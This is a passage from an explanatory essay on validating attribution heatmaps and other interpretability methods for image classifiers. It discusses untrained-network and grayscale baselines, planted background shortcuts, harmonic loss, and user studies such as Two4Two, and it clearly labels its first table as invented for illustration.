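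Two baselines help interpret the scores. One applies the same attribution method to a network of the same design with random weights. The other is an edge detector, which uses no network.

The numbers in this table are invented for a mask that covers a fifth of each image, so a random map would have a mask share of 0.20.

| Images and backgrounds | Accuracy | Accuracy, reassigned backgrounds | Mask share | Mask share, untrained network | Mask share, edge detector | Readability |
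|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, random | 97% | 97% | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 88% |
| Colour, label-linked | 99% | 31% | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 41% |
| Gray, random | 94% | 94% | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 62% |
| Gray, label-linked | 98% | 42% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 39% |

On colour images with random backgrounds, the method scores well above both baselines. On gray images, it barely beats the edge detector, although the network still classifies 94% of the digits correctly. The good result in colour therefore depended on the digits being yellow. The gray heatmaps could still be correct, because without colour the network may need the surrounding pixels to tell a stroke from a bright patch. They may also mark places where strokes appear in other images, as gradients did in BlockMNIST.

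The best evidence for the method comes from comparing random and label-linked backgrounds in colour. The network trained on linked backgrounds fails when the backgrounds are reassigned, so it relies on them, and its heatmaps move away from the digit. The baselines score the same on both kinds of background, so the pictures can't explain the change. But this doesn't show that the heatmaps mark the right part of the background, because the experimenter doesn't know which part the network uses.

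Other results would need a different reading:

- Suppose the mask share stayed at 0.65 for the colour network with linked backgrounds, while its accuracy on reassigned backgrounds still fell to 31%. The heatmaps would then be highlighting a digit that the network largely ignores. With a method that uses late layers, the features at the digit's position might contain information about the background.
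- If both figures stayed high, the network never learned the link, and this version would reveal nothing about whether the method can detect a shortcut.
- If the gray network with linked backgrounds did well on reassigned ones and the colour network did not, the colour network's shortcut was probably the colours of the backgrounds. The gray pictures might still contain a usable shortcut that this network didn't learn.
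- If accuracy on gray images with random backgrounds fell to 60%, many digits might no longer be legible. A low mask share would then be weak evidence against the method.

Small differences in mask share are weak evidence unless the experimenter trains many networks. Lee and colleagues found that mask share had a standard deviation above 0.2 between training runs when backgrounds were informative. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the average for five networks has a standard error of about 0.09, and the average for twenty has one of about 0.045.

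The mask share also can't detect a shortcut in the digit's own colour. A network that classifies Colored MNIST by colour alone still relies on the pixels in the strokes, so a correct heatmap would have a perfect mask share. Recolouring the test digits would reveal the shortcut.

### Why an untrained network is a useful baseline

Evidence from language models shows how misleading a readability score can be without this baseline. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) studies sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. To score a feature, a language model reads passages that activate the feature and writes a description of it. It then uses the description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activate the feature.

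The researchers compared trained models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with copies whose weights they had replaced with random values. In many settings, especially with larger models, features from the trained and random models got similar scores. The scores fell to about chance when the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, so they weren't meaningless. A random network apparently preserves enough of the structure of text to produce features that are easy to describe, such as one that responds to a single word.

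Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, but in random models they did not. A second measurement could therefore show a difference that the readability score didn't capture. The readability score separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models, and earlier work found clear differences between the two in a one-layer language model and in models trained on chess games.

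A similar effect is plausible in image networks, though the study did not test them. An untrained convolutional network still preserves many of a digit's edges, so a readable picture of its activity wouldn't show that it had learned anything.

### What a background would change for harmonic loss

The readable weights in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* come from a one-layer network on plain MNIST. The images are already gray, so only the background control applies. The network compares an image x with a weight picture w_i for each class and turns the distances into probabilities:

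d_i = ‖w_i − x‖

p_i = (1/d_i^n) / (sum of 1/d_j^n over all classes j)

A larger n makes the probabilities more sensitive to distance. The probability of a class reaches 1 when the image equals that class's weight picture, so training pulls each weight picture towards the images of its class, which is why the weights look like digits.

Readable weights don't imply a different kind of decision, however. The predicted class is the one with the smallest distance, which is also the one with the largest value of

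w_i · x − ‖w_i‖²/2

This is an ordinary linear score plus a constant. A cross-entropy network with the same weights and constants would make the same predictions. Adding the same picture to all ten of that network's weight pictures would change all its scores equally, so its predictions would stay the same even if the weights became unreadable.

The clean border depends on the black background. In cross-entropy training, the update to a weight is proportional to its pixel's value, so if black is coded as 0, a weight on a pixel that is always black keeps its random starting value unless the experimenter adds a penalty on large weights. Harmonic loss instead pulls the weight towards the pixel's value, which in this case is 0.

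Random backgrounds would help remove stray border weights from the cross-entropy network, as added noise does. The harmonic weights at the border would move towards the average background brightness and no longer be near zero. A reader would have to look for border weights that are equal across all ten classes, since only differences between classes affect the prediction.

Noise would also bring the distances closer together. Suppose the weight pictures are class averages, and a plain digit has a squared distance of 40 from its own class and 50 from the next closest class. With n = 28, the square root of the number of pixels, the odds for the correct class are (50/40)^14, or about 23 to 1.

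Adding independent background noise with values spread evenly from 0 to 1 halves the contrast of white strokes, which divides the original squared distances by four. If the background covers 80% of the image, its 627 pixels, each with a variance of 1/12, add about 52 to both distances. The odds fall to (64.5/62)^14, or about 1.7 to 1. Training might compensate by moving the weights away from the class averages, which would probably make the weights less readable.

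A background linked to the label would be a fairer test. If every 3 had the same photograph behind it, the photograph should appear in the weight picture for 3, and a reader could spot the shortcut. The case for harmonic loss also rests on tasks other than digit images. In one of the paper's arithmetic tasks, the network's internal codes for numbers formed a circle, which matches the structure of the task.

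### Phase extrapolation on coloured digits

Mahdisoltani, Mahdisoltani and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Steerable Lens*, present a method that gradually redraws an image as a member of another class. It splits the image into wave-like patterns at several scales and orientations. Each pattern has an amplitude A, which sets its strength, and a phase Φ, which sets its position. The method uses the network's gradient towards the new class to calculate a phase shift ΔΦ for each pattern, then applies it k times:

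Φ_k = Φ_0 + k × ΔΦ

A_k = A_0

On plain MNIST, a 3 that turns into an 8 gradually closes its openings.

The researchers then made two coloured versions of MNIST. In the first, each digit has a random colour and the ten classes stay the same, so colour is irrelevant. Redrawing a digit left its colour essentially unchanged, and the researchers concluded that the network had learned to ignore colour. In the second, every combination of digit and colour is a separate class. When the method redrew a digit as a class with a different colour, it typically added a diffuse blob of that colour, which could drift outside the digit even as the network's confidence rose.

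Changing the role of colour while keeping the digits is a good test, but part of the first result follows from the formula. A pure red digit on black has empty green and blue channels, so every pattern in them has an amplitude of 0 and shifting the phases there changes nothing. The digit would stay red even if the network classified by colour alone. A yellow digit is more informative because its red and green channels could move apart.

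Applying the method to an untrained network, and to one that relies on colour, would show how much of the result comes from the formula. Measuring accuracy on recoloured test digits would check more directly whether the network ignores colour. The paper describes its colour results in words and pictures, without measurements, and its digits have no added backgrounds.

### Whether people notice a planted shortcut

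A heatmap may contain the right information without helping anyone find a shortcut. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) introduces a dataset for testing this with people. Its images show two invented animals made of blocks, which differ mainly in whether their legs point inwards or outwards. The experimenter can link other properties, such as the animal's colour, to the class. In a first study, 30 people looked at images sorted by the network's score. The leg position was obvious to 83% of them, but only 43% noticed that the network used colour.

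*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) compared such a grid of sorted images with two explanation methods, counterfactuals and concepts. Counterfactuals redraw an image so that the network's score changes. Concepts are groups of example images with highlighted regions, which an algorithm finds in the network's internal activity. The researchers recruited 240 people and kept 192 after checking their written answers. Each person saw one kind of explanation and judged whether each property was relevant to the network. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%.

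| Property | Sorted images | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (main difference) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Animal's colour (linked to class) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (linked to class) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background colour (not linked) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Average of all five properties | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals helped people find the colour shortcut, but they also led more people to think the background mattered. The redrawn images changed the background slightly, and 12 of the 21 people who mentioned the change concluded that the background was relevant. Counterfactuals were not significantly better than sorted images overall. Concepts did worse than guessing, partly because colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so highlighting a region can't show which of them matters. Heatmaps of coloured digits have the same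 limitation.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays and dog photographs. They counted a network as relying on a shortcut if adding it to images from other classes switched more than 85% of predictions to the class it was linked to.

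The researchers compared each heatmap with one that marked only the shortcut, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. On dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that ignored it, so a user could not have told the two kinds of network apart by checking whether the heatmap marked the tag. On X-rays of hands, the scores were 0.65 and 0.56, a small difference in the right direction. None of the four attribution methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

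Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate how willing they would be to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some knew which shortcuts to look for. The table shows median ratings for the network that relied on a shortcut. SmoothGrad is an attribution method, TCAV measures how strongly the network responds to a concept that the user names, and influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction.

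| Explanation | No warning | Warned about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that people rejected the network only when they had both TCAV and a warning. Without a warning, the median rating with SmoothGrad was 3 for this network and 4 for a sound one, so the heatmaps may have made people somewhat more doubtful. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well unknown shortcuts are detected and reaches a more favorable conclusion about some explanations.

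These studies suggest a better readability test for the two-by-two design. Readers could see heatmaps from several networks, without knowing how the experimenter trained them, and judge which networks depend on the background. Naming the digit in a heatmap shows only that the digit is visible.

Such a test needs its own control, because people can succeed without understanding the explanation. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a trial in which people saw images that strongly activated a network's feature and images that barely activated it, then chose which of two other images contained the feature. They could find the answer from the weakly activating images alone, which made it clear that the feature was not corn. As a control, the researchers replaced the strongly activating images with ones that revealed little or nothing about the feature. If the test measured only understanding,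 people should then have scored 50%.

### Grayscale controls on interpretability claims

Few studies seem to have used a grayscale control to test an interpretability claim directly. The one clear published example is the study of typical colours by Chen and colleagues, who used gray pictures to check that their probes weren't simply detecting the visible colour. For a medium-sized version of DINOv2, the probe's accuracy fell from 77.0% on colour pictures to 43.8% on equalised gray ones. Always naming the most common colour gives 14% accuracy, so the probe lost about half of its advantage over that baseline when the visible colour was removed.

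The rest survived in all four sizes of DINOv2 the researchers tested. Accuracy on equalised gray pictures rose from 41.8% for the smallest, with 22 million parameters, to 48.0% for the largest, with 1.1 billion. The researchers did not retrain the networks on gray pictures or vary the backgrounds, so the study covers only part of the two-by-two design. Backgrounds could matter, since leaves in the background might help a probe guess that an object is green.

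A broader count might include *Planckian Jitter* (2022), which uses gray images to measure how much a single unit in a network depends on colour:

colour selectivity = 1 − (total activation on gray images) / (total activation on colour images)

The paper treats units with a value above 0.25 as highly selective for colour and those below 0.1 as practically colour-blind. This classification describes what a unit responds to, but it doesn't test whether another explanation of the unit is correct.

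Other studies examine colour without a grayscale control. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) study networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with stored examples. Their method estimates how much hue, saturation, shape, texture and contrast each contribute to a match. For instance, it can show that a network matched two patches by texture when a person would have considered them different.

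Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested an explanation by swapping colour channels. Their method removes as much of an image as it can while preserving the network's prediction. The remaining pixels were mostly yellow for school buses and mostly edges with little colour for minivans. This suggested that the network needed colour to recognise the buses but not the minivans.

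After the swap, the network still recognized 83.3% of the 21 minivans it had originally classified correctly, but only 8.3% of the 42 school buses. The samples are small, and swapping colours is a different test from removing them. Still, the explanations had correctly indicated which class the network would recognize less often when the colours changed.
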